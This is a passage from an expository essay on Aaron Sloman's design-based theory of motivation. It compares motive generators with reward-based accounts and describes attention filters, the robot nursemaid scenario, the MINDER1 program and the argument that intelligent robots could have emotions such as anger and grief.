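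The invented robot also has an obvious fault. When it pushes the ball, it sees the ball roll, and the copying mechanism produces the same desire again, so it might go on pushing until its battery ran out. A rule against copying events that the robot has just caused would prevent this, and a comparator that puts recharging first would make it stop to recharge. So a generator can easily produce motives that don't benefit the robot. Such a generator could still be useful, because a robot that repeats what it sees will find out a great deal about which actions move which objects, even though it never set out to learn.

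Sloman's argument does not depend on whether evolution, learning or an engineer produced the copying mechanism. The design is far too simple to be a theory of people, but a counterexample only has to be possible, and nothing in this one is difficult to program. It shows that motivation does not have to be based on reward, but leaves open whether a machine could become very intelligent without reward.

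### The case for reward

An attractive argument for the reward-based view starts from the fact that an agent cannot do everything at once, so its possible behaviours have to compete. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) concludes that some mechanism must be able to weigh any behaviour against any other that might replace it, and takes prospective reward to be the basis of the comparison. Reward in this sense need not involve deliberate choice, or even consciousness, since it can influence behaviour during sleep.

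The argument shows that an agent needs some way of selecting, but the invented robot selects by recency without comparing rewards. A better argument for a common scale is that it saves work. An agent with 100 possible motives needs 4,950 rules if it has a separate rule for each pair, but only 100 numbers if it gives each motive a number. It can also add a new motive by giving it a number, without comparing it with every old one.

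In a note added to his book in 2001, Sloman complained that decisions based only on numbers lose information about how subgoals are related and what compromises are possible. Suppose two friends invite someone to dinner on the same evening. A person who scores the invitations will accept the one with the higher score, while a person who considers why each friend wants company may think of bringing them together. An agent could score that option too, but it has to think of it first, and the original scores do not help with that.

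The psychiatrist George Ainslie applies the idea of competition for reward to emotions. *Emotion as Motivated Behavior* treats them as behaviours that compete "in the common market of motivation" and differ from behaviours such as paying attention only in producing significant reward of their own. Ainslie uses *hyperbolic discounting* to explain how this account can include anger and dread, which people often wish they did not have. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

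A common formula values a reward at its size divided by one plus its delay. With delays in days, a reward of 6 available now is worth 6, and a reward of 10 available tomorrow is worth 5, so the agent takes the smaller one. Ten days earlier, the same rewards are worth about 0.55 and 0.83, so the agent prefers the larger one. Ainslie can therefore explain an outburst of anger as a brief reward that the person prefers at the time, even though they would have chosen calm in advance. He argues that with conventional discounting, people would plan the most rewarding emotions, and a modeller would have to use built-in or conditioned reflexes to impose unpleasant ones.

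Motive generators offer a different explanation of unwelcome wants. A jealous man may want to read his partner's messages because his jealousy produces that want whenever she smiles at her phone, whether or not reading them would bring him any reward. Ainslie would look for a brief reward in the checking, or in the jealousy itself. Someone could test the two accounts by removing every such reward and seeing whether the urge continued, but it would be hard to know when all the rewards were gone.

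The best-known statement of confidence in reward in AI is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They work in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximise the total over time. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. They therefore think a simple reward in a rich environment could produce perception, memory and social skill without a designer having to specify each one.

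This hypothesis is compatible with the minimal robot, because Silver and colleagues claim that reward could be sufficient to produce intelligence, whereas Sloman's design shows that it is not necessary for motivation. The minimal design provides almost no evidence about which approach is more likely to produce a capable robot, because the robot's abilities come ready-made in its planner and perceptual system. Reinforcement learning has produced systems that learned to play Go and many video games at a very high level, and Sloman reports nothing comparable in his note.

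Reward can also train an agent without being what the agent wants. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent need not aim at reward. A trainer might reward the ball robot for moving things and so produce a mechanism that makes it want to move them. The finished robot could then run without any reward signal, and its motives would come from its architecture even though it was trained with reward.

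### Rewards that come from inside

Some reinforcement learning researchers have tried to account for play and curiosity by giving agents *intrinsic* rewards, which the agent computes itself from something like the novelty of what it sees, rather than rewards for completing a task the designer has set. In the 2017 paper *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave an agent a reward equal to its error in predicting the consequences of its own actions. Such an agent, if it had never pushed a ball, would predict the result badly and earn a high reward. As its predictions improved, the reward would shrink and the agent would move on to something else, without the extra rule that the invented robot needed to make it leave the ball alone.

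An intrinsic reward based on prediction error can also produce pointless repetition, though for a different reason. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so the television kept supplying reward and slowed the agent's exploration of the maze.

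Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked a more basic question in their 2009 paper *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separated an agent's reward from its *fitness*, a measure of success that the agent never sees, and searched for the reward function that would lead a learning agent to the greatest fitness. In one experiment, a simulated animal gained fitness only from not being hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward function they found also rewarded the animal for not being thirsty. Drinking mattered to fitness only because it made eating possible, but rewarding the relief of thirst directly helped because the animal had a limited life in which to learn that connection.

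The result fits Sloman's distinction between an agent's own purposes and the purposes its behaviour serves. It gives a reason why a designer, or evolution, might make an agent directly value something that is useful only as a means. But the experiment used only reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether a motive generator that produced the goal of drinking would have done as well as a reward for drinking.

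Later systems come even closer to motive generators. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, by Ashvin Nair and colleagues in 2018, describes a robot that learns to generate images like those it has seen, and then practises making the world match one of them. As in Sloman's design, what the robot has perceived supplies what it tries to bring about. But the robot also receives a reward based on how close it gets, which it uses to learn how to reach such goals. In 2022, Cédric Colas and colleagues reviewed research on *autotelic* agents, which set their own goals. In their scheme, a goal comes with a function that measures progress towards it. An agent can therefore use a generator to choose what to try and a reward to learn how to do it.

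Reward can also shape the generator. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both invent programming problems and solve them. The model earned nothing for inventing a problem that it always or never solved. For other problems, it earned one minus the proportion of attempts that succeeded, so a problem it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. Although the model invented the problems, the researchers chose the rule for rewarding them. In Sloman's terms, reward here performs part of the function of a generator of generators.

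### Redescribing the robot as a maximiser

A defender of reward can accept everything about how the minimal robot works and still correctly reply that it behaves exactly as if it were maximising something. The same is true of any agent. If an observer knows what an agent will do in every possible situation, given its history, the observer can define a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent does that and 0 for each step on which it does anything else. The agent then earns the maximum possible reward on every step, so it maximises its total reward.

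The proof is too general because it applies to everything. A robot that drives off a table maximises a reward for driving off tables, and a paperweight maximises a reward for staying where it is. The observer also has to know the behaviour before writing down the reward, so the description can't be used to predict anything new.

A more useful redescription would be a short formula that also predicts what the robot will do in unfamiliar situations. Someone might propose that the invented robot gets a reward for reproducing events it has recently seen, and correctly predict that it will push a door after seeing one swing. This would tell us something real about the robot, but it would not show that the robot calculates the reward, just as light taking the quickest path from air into water does not show that light compares paths. To get the details right, the formula would also have to include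 which desire the selector has just picked. The reward would then depend on the contents of the desire store, so the observer would need to know about the architecture to state the formula.

Researchers have worked out when goals can be redescribed as reward maximisation in a less trivial way. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues studied rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and found tasks that no such reward can express.

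Suppose a delivery robot must drive on the same side of the road in two streets, but either side will do. If always keeping left and always keeping right both earn the highest possible reward, then left and right must be equally good in each street. Keeping left in one street and right in the other, which the task forbids, then earns the highest reward too. The designer can solve this by letting the reward depend on which side the robot chose earlier. But the more of the robot's history the reward may depend on, the closer the redescription comes to the one that works for paperweights.

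*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) states the conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Among other things, the agent must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Beaudoin and Sloman had denied in 1991 that people meet either condition. They saw no common scale for comparing a goal that serves a person's health with one that serves their friendships, and they claimed that people's orderings of their goals are not in fact transitive.

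If they are right, reward maximisation does not accurately describe human motives, though some would say it describes how people ought to choose. Peter Vamplew and colleagues discussed similar cases in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues. Based on these cases, they recommended giving an agent a separate reward for each objective, so that it does not have to combine them into one number in advance.

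Changing an agent's mechanism can help to show whether it works by reward. In a robot that compares expected rewards, an engineer could halve the value it gives to rolling balls and see it turn to boxes instead. The minimal robot has no such value, so the engineer would have to alter the copying rule or the selector. This kind of test is harder to do on people. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* refers to growing knowledge of how options compete on the basis of prospective reward, but notes that this knowledge does not specifically concern emotions. This knowledge supports a role for reward when people choose between the things they want, but they might have come to want those things in some other way.

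## How a motive gets attention and is chosen

Suppose the teacher in the soup example hears about her neighbour's broken leg while she is adding up exam marks that the school needs by noon. Her kindness immediately produces a wish to help him, but working out how would take the same limited capacity that she is using for the sums. If no new motive could interrupt her, she would keep adding even if the kitchen caught fire, but if every new motive could, she would never finish anything.

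Sloman proposed an *attention filter*, a mechanism with a variable threshold that keeps less insistent motives from taking up limited thinking capacity. By 1991 he was at the University of Birmingham, where he and his student Luc Beaudoin worked out what should happen to a motive before and after it passes the filter. They did this by specifying an agent that could run a nursery of robot babies. Another student, Ian Wright, later built a simpler version of the agent.

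### Getting through the filter

A motive's *insistence* is its power to get through the attention filter. The agent considers a motive only if its insistence is higher than the current threshold. The teacher's wish to help exists as soon as her kindness produces it, but she doesn't weigh it against her other aims or plan for it until it passes the filter.

*Prolegomena to a Theory of Communication and Affect* (Sloman, 1992) defined high insistence in terms of a tendency to penetrate the filter. A tendency may have no visible effect, just as a brittle glass may never break. For example, a wish to help could be highly insistent all morning without interrupting someone's sums, because the filter's threshold could be higher still.

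Beaudoin and Sloman wanted the threshold to vary with the urgency and importance of whatever the agent is currently planning. To use invented numbers, a wish with an insistence of 5 would get through while the teacher was dusting shelves, when her threshold was 2, but not while she was finishing the marks at ten to twelve, when it was 8. In Simon's theory, by contrast, hunger interrupts when it reaches its own threshold, whatever the person is doing.

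Insistence is an estimate of a motive's importance and urgency, and the agent has to make it very quickly. If the teacher had to think carefully about her neighbour to decide whether he deserved attention, she would already be distracted from the sums. The mechanism that sets insistence can therefore use only a few cues, so its estimates will sometimes be wrong.

The nursery provides examples of both kinds of mistake. Ditches surround it, and robot nannies send a signal when they see a baby near one. The intensity of the signal, which is the basis for its insistence, is inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the ditch. Suppose the intensity is 60 divided by the distance, and the filter's threshold is 5 (these figures are invented):

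- *False alarm.* A baby 6 units from the ditch is moving away from it. The intensity is 10, so the signal gets through and interrupts more useful work.
- *Missed danger.* A baby 20 units from the ditch is heading straight for it at 10 units per time step. The intensity is 3, so the filter blocks the signal. One step later the baby is 10 units away and the signal, now at 6, gets through. But the baby will fall in after one more step, and the nearest nanny may be two steps away.

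A designer could correct both mistakes by including the baby's speed and direction in the rule, but each extra factor makes the estimate slower. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. A threshold of 2 would let in the signal about the fast baby, along with many trivial ones. A threshold of 11 would stop the false alarm but also block the signal about a baby 6 units away that was about to fall in.

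The agent estimates a motive's insistence before it has thought about the motive, so a motive can be insistent without being worth acting on. It may even keep coming back after the agent has considered and rejected it. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of someone in love, whose thoughts about the person they love tend to interrupt their other thoughts. Sloman's account of emotion as perturbance starts from cases like this.

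### Judging a motive

Once a motive has passed the filter, the agent can examine it more carefully. Beaudoin and Sloman say the agent may need to assess importance, urgency, cost and opportunity, usually by comparing the motive with others.

*Importance* is how desirable a goal is according to the agent's own rules for ordering goals. Like motives, importance can be derivative or non-derivative. Non-derivative importance may reflect the agent's moral or aesthetic preferences.

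*Urgency* comes in two forms. *Terminal urgency* is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the 5 o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. *Gradual urgency* relates time to how well the agent can achieve the goal, or to how much damage a delay will do. If a student loses 5 points for each day an essay is late, an essay that would have earned 70 points on the due date will earn 65 the next day and 50 after four days.

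Suppose this student wants to catch the 5 o'clock train, but the essay is due today and still needs two hours' work. The essay may matter far more than the train. But the student will miss the train by staying to finish the essay, and will lose only 5 points by finishing it tomorrow. So it makes sense to act first on the less important motive. If it is 4:45 and the station is a ten-minute walk away, the student has only five minutes to decide.

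Urgency can rise and fall over time. A gardener's goal of planting seeds becomes urgent in spring, pointless once the season has passed, and urgent again the next year. In other cases, delay affects the chance of a loss without affecting its size. The longer a bicycle stands unlocked outside, the more likely someone is to steal it. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent an hour, it would be about 18 per cent over ten hours. An agent that considered only deadlines would have no reason to lock the bicycle, because locking it has no deadline.

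*Cost* covers the internal and external resources that a goal would use, including the time needed to plan for it and any other goals the agent would have to give up. Beaudoin and Sloman criticised the programming language Prolog for ignoring cost. Prolog attempts its goals in the order in which they appear, and unless a programmer adds extra control, it can't skip one because it would be too hard to prove.

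An *opportunity* is a situation that makes one or more goals easier to achieve. If the teacher passes a greengrocer on her way to deliver the marks, buying leeks will take almost no extra time. An agent may temporarily put an opportune goal ahead of others, and may put off an important goal because it would be harder to pursue now.

The agent will often have too little time or information to assess all this properly, so it needs rules of thumb here too. These differ from the rules that set insistence because they apply to motives the agent is already considering. The agent can also assess some motives less thoroughly than others. Someone who discovers a fire in the house need not estimate the downsides of leaving, and a sufficiently insistent motive may reach the planner without any assessment.

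### Scheduling thought

Assessing and planning use up thinking capacity, so the agent must also decide which thinking to do next. It chooses a process, such as assessing or planning, and the goals to run it on. Beaudoin and Sloman call this *deliberation scheduling*.

The best order for thinking about goals may differ from the best order for acting on them. The teacher might think briefly about the soup first, because she needs to know when the shop closes, and then finish the marks before going out. Beaudoin and Sloman use a separate term, *metaplanning*, for deciding the order of activities. Metaplanning is a kind of deliberation, so the agent has to schedule it too.

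This could lead to an endless series of decisions about what to decide next. To prevent that, the scheduler must be fast and able to act on partial results. If a goal initially appears very important and very urgent, the scheduler can start the planning process without first estimating how long it will take. The scheduler must therefore run at the same time as assessment, so that it can cut assessment short.

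Planning also has to be interruptible. Most planning programs of the time produced a solution only if they ran to the end, so if one was interrupted nine minutes into a ten-minute run, the agent would have no plan. Beaudoin and Sloman wanted the nursemaid to plan more as people often do, making better plans when given more time. They cite Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who in 1988 called such procedures *anytime algorithms*. After one minute, such a planner might have only the first few actions, or a solution to the hardest part of the problem, but the agent could start with that and work out the rest along the way.

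To resume a plan after an interruption, an agent needs Simon's record of where it stopped, and it must also decide whether the plan still makes sense. If a baby has wandered away from the ditch in the meantime, the nursemaid should drop its plan to move the baby. The agent can also avoid some interruptions by estimating how much time it has and choosing a planning method that fits.

### Motives without a single ranking

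Beaudoin and Sloman argued that motives have only a *partial order*, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others have none. They concluded that an agent often cannot give each motive a single score, although doing so would save it work.

People often act on considerations that are not quantities. One example in the 1991 paper is an administrator whose norm is not to tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds. When he realises that a proposal to his committee would involve such discrimination, he may oppose the proposal or try to change it. Someone could represent his norm as an infinite penalty, but he does not need a number to see that the proposal breaks the norm. The penalty would also be of little use, because it would be the same for every proposal that broke the norm, however much worse one was than another.

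An order can be partial. Suppose someone can go for a long run, go for a short run, have dinner with an old friend, or have a quick drink with the friend. The long run is better for their health than the short one, and the dinner is better for the friendship than the drink, but these facts don't determine whether the long run is better than the dinner. The ranking could also change with circumstances, for example if a doctor has just warned them about their heart.

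Philosophers can test whether a person is indifferent between two options, in which case the two could have equal scores, by slightly improving one of them. If the scores are equal, any small improvement should settle the choice. But someone who cannot choose between the run and the dinner will probably still be unable to choose if the restaurant offers a free dessert. This suggests that the options lack a ranking, although it might also mean that the person has only a vague idea of the options' values.

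When several measures matter, pairwise choices can even go round in a circle. In this invented example, a person has three motives and compares them by importance, urgency and cheapness, where 1 is the best rank:

| Motive | Importance | Urgency | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a job | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| See a distant dentist about an aching tooth | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Buy a birthday card | 3 | 2 | 1 |

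The person chooses between any two motives by taking the one that does better on at least two of the three measures. The job application beats the dentist on importance and ease, the dentist beats the card on importance and urgency, and the card beats the job application on urgency and ease. These preferences are *intransitive*, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The job application would have to score higher than the dentist, and the dentist higher than the card, but the card would also have to score higher than the job application.

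Beaudoin and Sloman cited no experiment for their claim that people's orderings of motives are intransitive, but they did cite a 1945 paper in which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that networks of neurons could produce circular preferences. Their argument against a single score does not depend on intransitivity, because one pair of motives that cannot be ranked is enough to support it.

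An agent with a partial order must still act when two motives are unranked. It can look for an action that serves both, take advantage of an opportunity, or deal first with the motive that arrived first. A circle is more troublesome because the outcome depends on which two motives the agent compares first. If the person above compares the job application with the dentist, and then the winner with the card, they will buy the card. If they compare the dentist with the card first, they will apply for the job.

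### The robot nursemaid

Sloman first described the robot nursemaid in an unpublished 1986 scenario, which Beaudoin and Sloman turned into a detailed specification. The nursemaid is an immobile machine outside a nursery of eight play areas, arranged in four sections of two. Fences and opaque walls divide the areas, and gates connect them. Babies arrive and leave through Area 1. Area 2 contains an infirmary, and Area 4 contains the only battery-recharging point.

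The babies, which are also robots, can fall into a ditch, run out of power or become ill. When overcrowded, they hit each other. Some develop a lasting tendency to do this, and the nursemaid must isolate these "thugs" until they lose it. Injured babies recover in the infirmary, but only while a nanny is present, and more slowly if there are more than three of them. The presence of a dead baby makes the others more likely to fall ill.

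The nursemaid learns about all this from the nannies and acts only through them. Nannies are simple robots that can see through fences but not through walls. They cannot communicate with each other, and they move to another section only on the nursemaid's orders. Most can carry one baby at a time. Their batteries also run down, and a nanny without power must be carried by two ordinary nannies or one strong one.

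The nursemaid's role is to ensure the well-being of as many babies as possible. Beaudoin and Sloman gave it a separate disposition to look after each baby, and these dispositions generate non-derivative goals, which are not derived from a single top-level goal. Goals for the same baby can conflict. For example, a baby that is both injured and low on power needs to be in the infirmary and at the recharge point. Other things being equal, the nursemaid favours older, faster and healthier babies, and this preference works as a motive comparator.

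Signals have three parts: an intensity, a sender, and a description of the problem. Beaudoin and Sloman write the signal for a missing baby as `signal(5, nursemaid, missing(Bc))`, where 5 is the intensity and Bc is the baby. Their sample scenario uses three signals with these numbers:

| Time | Sender | Intensity | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nursemaid, to itself | 3 | Area 2 has 4 babies, one more than is safe |
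| 14 | Nanny Nc | 4 | Baby Bi, in Area 1, has a battery charge of only 4 |
| 16 | Nursemaid, to itself | 5 | Baby Bc is missing |

The nursemaid sends itself some signals because no nanny has enough information to send them. For example, no nanny can detect that a baby has wandered into a section without nannies.

The scenario doesn't specify the filter's threshold, so suppose it is 2. The signals about overcrowding and the low battery both pass. The nursemaid considers the overcrowding first, perhaps because that signal arrived first, even though its intensity is lower. It orders nanny Nd to carry one of the babies from Area 2 to Area 1. If it were short of time, it could let Nd choose the baby nearest the gate. The nursemaid would then have less to think about, but delegation can lead to worse plans. Nannies don't know how crowded the other areas are, so a nanny that chose its own route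 might carry a baby through a dangerous crowd.

The nursemaid then starts to consider what to do about Bi. Using the measures described above, it could recognise that the goal of recharging Bi has a terminal urgency, because Bi's battery will eventually run out. If Bi used one unit of charge per time step, it would have four steps left. The nursemaid also has an opportunity, since Nc has just reported Bi's position and so is probably close by.

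Before the nursemaid finishes planning for Bi, its monitoring process, which has kept running, infers that Bc is not visible anywhere. Because Bc is an old baby, the signal is intense enough to pass the filter and interrupt the planning. The nursemaid asks every nanny to send back a view of its area, and schedules a single searcher to go out if Bc is still missing a few steps later. It can do nothing more about Bc until the reports arrive, so it returns to Bi.

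The nursemaid orders Nc to take Bi to the recharge point in Area 4. This would overcrowd Area 4, so it orders nanny Nb to move a baby from there to Area 3. There is still no news of Bc, and the nursemaid has received reports from every section except the fourth. It infers that Bc may be there and sends nanny Na to bring Bc back to Area 4.

These decisions are reasonable but far from perfect. While the nursemaid is dealing with Bi and Bc, it does not attend to another baby, Ba, whose battery is also low. And if adding Bi would have overcrowded Area 4, Nb has made room for only one more baby, so bringing Bc there as well will overcrowd it. The nursemaid will presumably notice this and send itself another signal.

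If a nanny had reported a baby at the very edge of a ditch at time 13, and the nursemaid had raised its threshold to 6 while it planned the rescue, the filter would have blocked the signals about Bi and Bc. The problems would have remained, though. A low-battery signal becomes more intense as the charge falls, and a missing-baby signal becomes more intense as time passes without news of the baby. A nanny may also report the same problem several times, so the nursemaid has to keep track of which motives it has already dealt with to avoid sending two nannies to fetch the same baby.

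The scenario depends on the nursemaid being able to think about only a few things at a time. Beaudoin and Sloman imposed this limit because people have it. An engineer could relax it by installing a faster processor, and the nursemaid would then have less need for a filter to protect its thinking. But it would still need to choose between motives, because it has only a few nannies and none can be in two places at once.

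### Reacting without deliberating

Other researchers besides Beaudoin and Sloman were trying to design agents for a fast and unpredictable world. From about 1986, many people in AI complained that conventional planning programs could not cope with events outside the agent's control, and they built systems that relied mainly on quick reactions.

James Firby's 1987 model used *reactive action packages*. Each package is an independent process with one aim and a set of ready-made methods for achieving it. If one method fails, the package can try another, which may succeed because the failed attempt has changed the situation. A package ends when it has achieved its aim, when it has tried all its methods, or when the conditions for using it no longer hold. Many packages can wait in the same queue, so the system can pursue several aims. But Beaudoin and Sloman pointed out that Firby did not address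 how an agent should assess, reject or postpone a goal. For instance, Firby's system could keep trying to recharge Bi, but it could not judge whether doing so was worthwhile when Bc was missing.

Philip Agre and David Chapman relied even less on plans. Their program Pengi plays an arcade game in which the player fights and escapes from bees by manoeuvring around blocks. The game is too fast for planning, so Pengi proposes several actions in response to what it currently perceives, and a process called *action arbitration* selects one. They thought that people improvise nearly all their activity in this way, using plans as a resource that guides action without determining it.

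The nursemaid also has to select between candidates, but its candidates are motives, and it may have to work out what action each one requires. It must consider problems in distant parts of the nursery, while Pengi considers only actions close at hand. Beaudoin and Sloman accepted that some emergencies call for a reflex, and their specification allows very intense signals to bypass normal processing. They objected to the assumption that people can always solve problems instantly. A quick reaction might be enough to get a baby away from a ditch, but to find space for Bi, the nursemaid had to consider the population of an area that Bi had not reached yet.

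This is a good argument for giving an agent some capacity to deliberate, but it doesn't show that the nursemaid's architecture would work. The reactive systems had the advantage of being running programs. Beaudoin and Sloman remarked that no existing psychological model had undergone a test as rigorous as the nursery, but in 1991 they had not tested their own design in it either.

### From specification to program

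Beaudoin was already trying to implement the model when the 1991 paper appeared. His 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, presents NML1, a much fuller design for the nursemaid. NML1 draws on Michael Georgeff's Procedural Reasoning System, an earlier design for agents that must respond to new events while carrying out plans. The thesis is mainly theory and design, and it is more valuable for its analysis of what an agent must do with its goals than for results from a finished program.

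Researchers at Birmingham also divided an agent's thinking into levels. *Management* processes deal with motives, for example by assessing them and making plans. *Meta-management* processes monitor and control the management processes. Someone who notices that they have spent an hour comparing hotels, and decides to book the next acceptable one, is using meta-management. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) describes the group's architectures as "broad and shallow", meaning they combine many capabilities but implement most of them in little depth. For example, the researchers could give the nursemaid a ready-made report about a baby instead of modelling how it recognises one, and concentrate on what it does next.

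Wright's program MINDER1 turned part of this research into a working simulation. Wright and Sloman (1997), in *MINDER1*, call it a "partial realisation" of their architecture for motive processing and attention. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who had been Sloman's colleague at Sussex, describes the MINDER programs in a chapter of Wyatt, Petters and Hogg's *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014). In her account, the nursemaid looks after the babies without any help. It has to feed them, try to keep them from falling into ditches, and take any that do fall in to a first-aid station. It has seven motives:

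- to feed a baby;
- to put a baby behind a protective fence, if there is one;
- to move a baby out of a ditch for first aid;
- to patrol the ditch;
- to build a fence;
- to move a baby to a safe distance from the ditch;
- to wander around the nursery, if no other motive is active.

The program has to choose between these motives as the situation changes. A baby crawling towards the ditch needs attention before one that is hungry, and a baby about to topple over the edge needs it sooner still. The nursemaid may therefore put a very hungry baby back in its cot to rescue another. Hunger becomes more urgent with time, so the nursemaid should feed the baby that has waited longest first. The nursemaid can abandon an interrupted task or return to it later.

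According to Boden, the nursemaid performs worse as the number of babies increases, much as a human nursemaid would. This is only weak evidence for the filter, because although an agent with limited attention would do worse with more babies, so would one that put all its motives in a simple queue. A better test would run the program with and without the filter, keeping everything else the same, and count how many babies each version saved. Wright and Sloman report the more distinctive result that interactions between parts of the architecture can produce perturbance, the disturbed control of attention that they regarded as characteristic of many emotional states.

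MINDER1 simulates much less than a whole mind. Its nursemaid has far fewer motives than any person, and most of them concern one ditch. Boden emphasises that the MINDER programs model only a very limited part of Sloman's theory, and notes that Sloman and Wright identified several important limitations themselves. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (1996), Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin saw the architecture as an early stage in the search for a deeper and more general design, and denied that they were presenting it as part of the causal structure of the human mind.

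One of the main gaps concerns insistence. In the nursery specification, the designers set each signal's intensity, so a dead baby always produces the same high intensity and a low battery produces one that depends on the charge. People must acquire their rules from evolution and experience, and those rules have to cover unforeseen situations. Beaudoin and Sloman suggested in 1991 that a more sophisticated nursemaid could learn its rules for assessing motives. The rules that set insistence are harder to improve this way, because the agent can find out that an alarm it let through was false but may never learn that its filter blocked a signal about a real danger. *Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Hudlicka and Hyniewska, 2017) still listed how a mind manages insistence as a question for future research.

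## The 1981 argument that intelligent robots will have emotions

A mechanism that filters motives before the agent has thought about them will sometimes let the wrong one through. Sloman and Croucher argued that this weakness would make intelligent robots capable of emotional states, even if nobody designed them to have any.

### The argument in steps

In his 1990 message, Sloman gave the key idea in a single sentence: the mechanisms such an agent needs "INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states". With the steps that he and his colleagues supplied elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

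1. An intelligent robot in the ordinary world will have many motives that do not all serve one goal, and new ones will keep arising.
2. It can think about only a few of them at a time.
3. Its surroundings change quickly and unpredictably, so some needs cannot wait until it has finished what it is doing.
4. It therefore needs mechanisms that notice urgent needs and interrupt or modify its current thinking.
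5. These mechanisms must work quickly, so they use little information and make mistakes.
6. A robot with such mechanisms can get into states in which one process disturbs another, sometimes to no good purpose.
7. Some of these states are emotions.
8. The robot can therefore have emotions.

The first four steps come largely from Simon. The idea that emotion involves disturbance is older. Oatley and Johnson-Laird trace it to the philosopher John Dewey, and they group Simon, Sloman and Croucher, and themselves among the "conflict" theorists, who hold that emotions arise when goals clash or something interrupts them. Sloman and Croucher derive the disturbance from requirements that a robot would face as much as a person.

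In their abstract, Sloman and Croucher also count the imagined fulfilment or violation of a motive among the causes of the disturbance. A student can imagine failing tomorrow's exam and be unable to think about anything else. A robot that represents possible futures to plan for them could be disturbed in the same way.

The disturbance need not stop what the agent is doing. In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) credit the 1981 work with the point that an insistent motive may make thinking more careful, faster or slower. A man waiting for a hospital to phone may keep working through his accounts but check every sum three times.

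### From "can" to "will"

The paper's title says that robots *will* have emotions, but the argument's conclusion is only that they can. Sloman (2004) restated the claim carefully in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, saying that the mechanisms would inevitably produce the *possibility* of emotional states.

Suppose a robot's attention filter processes 200 motives a day and wrongly lets through one in a thousand. The robot will then have a false alarm about every five days, so over a long working life false alarms are practically certain. But a false alarm is hardly an emotion, since the robot may look up, see that nothing is wrong and return to its work half a second later.

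An emotional state seems to require that the disturbance persist, or keep coming back, after the robot has decided to ignore it. An engineer could try to prevent this by letting the robot silence any motive it has considered and rejected. But the robot may have rejected the motive wrongly, or the situation may have changed since. People who can easily disconnect a smoke alarm tend to do it while they are cooking, when they are most likely to need it. A robot therefore benefits from an alarm that its deliberate thinking can't fully control, even though the alarm will sometimes keep ringing unnecessarily.

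How long a rejected motive persists depends on the robot's design. Sloman and Croucher's premises allow for a robot that silences a rejected motive for ten minutes and then reconsiders it. This would protect the robot against its own mistakes and produce very little that looked like anguish. The premises make it likely that an intelligent robot would be open to some unwanted disturbance, but they don't determine whether it would resemble a brief, mild worry or one that keeps a person awake for a week.

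The 1981 work compared emotion with *thrashing* in a computer's operating system. As Beaudoin and colleagues explain the analogy, thrashing can occur when a system has too many tasks for its resources. The computer may then spend most of its time moving data in and out of memory and get little useful work done. No one programs a thrashing routine, so the analogy supports the claim that a state can result from a system's design without being part of it. It also shows the limits of the prediction that intelligent robots will have emotions, since a computer with enough memory for its workload may never thrash.

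### Anger

The seventh step, that some of these disturbances are emotions, needs support from particular cases. In his 1987 paper, Sloman analysed anger as a combination of beliefs, motives and insistence.

Suppose a man discovers that a colleague has presented his research as her own. He believes she did it and that it violated something he cares about. These beliefs produce a new motive, a wish to make her suffer for it. The wish is non-derivative, meaning he would still have it even if he knew that hurting her would not get him the credit or stop her from doing it again. It is also insistent, so it keeps interrupting him while he tries to write a letter or listen to his children.

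Removing the ingredients one at a time produces different states. If he learned that a printer's error had put her name on the paper, he might still be upset about the result but would have no reason to be angry with her. If he wanted her punished only to protect other researchers, he would be following a policy rather than feeling anger. If he calmly decided to oppose her next promotion and didn't think about it again until the meeting, he would have a grudge or a plan, but not the disturbance that makes anger an emotion in Sloman's sense.

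The analysis also explains how someone can be angry for days and do nothing. The man may value his job too much to confront her, and his rules for choosing between motives may exclude the wish for revenge every time without making it less insistent.

The wish to hurt is the most doubtful condition for anger. A father who shouts at his small daughter for running into the road is angry, but he may not want her to suffer. The condition could be weakened to a wish to act against the person somehow, such as by scolding. That would cover the father, but it would make anger harder to distinguish from firm discipline, and the distinction would depend more on how insistent the wish is.

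### Grief

Grief is a harder case than anger for a theory about interruption, because it may last for years while anger can pass in minutes. Ian Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin took grief as their main example in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, using bereaved people's own descriptions of what had happened to them.

Their explanation starts before the death, with what they call the *attachment structure* that someone builds up while living with another person for a long time. Beaudoin, in *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, says it contains preferences, expectations, plans, evaluations and motive generators about that person, spread throughout the mind. For example, a wife wants to tell her husband a good joke she has heard, buys the bread he likes, and listens for the car at six.

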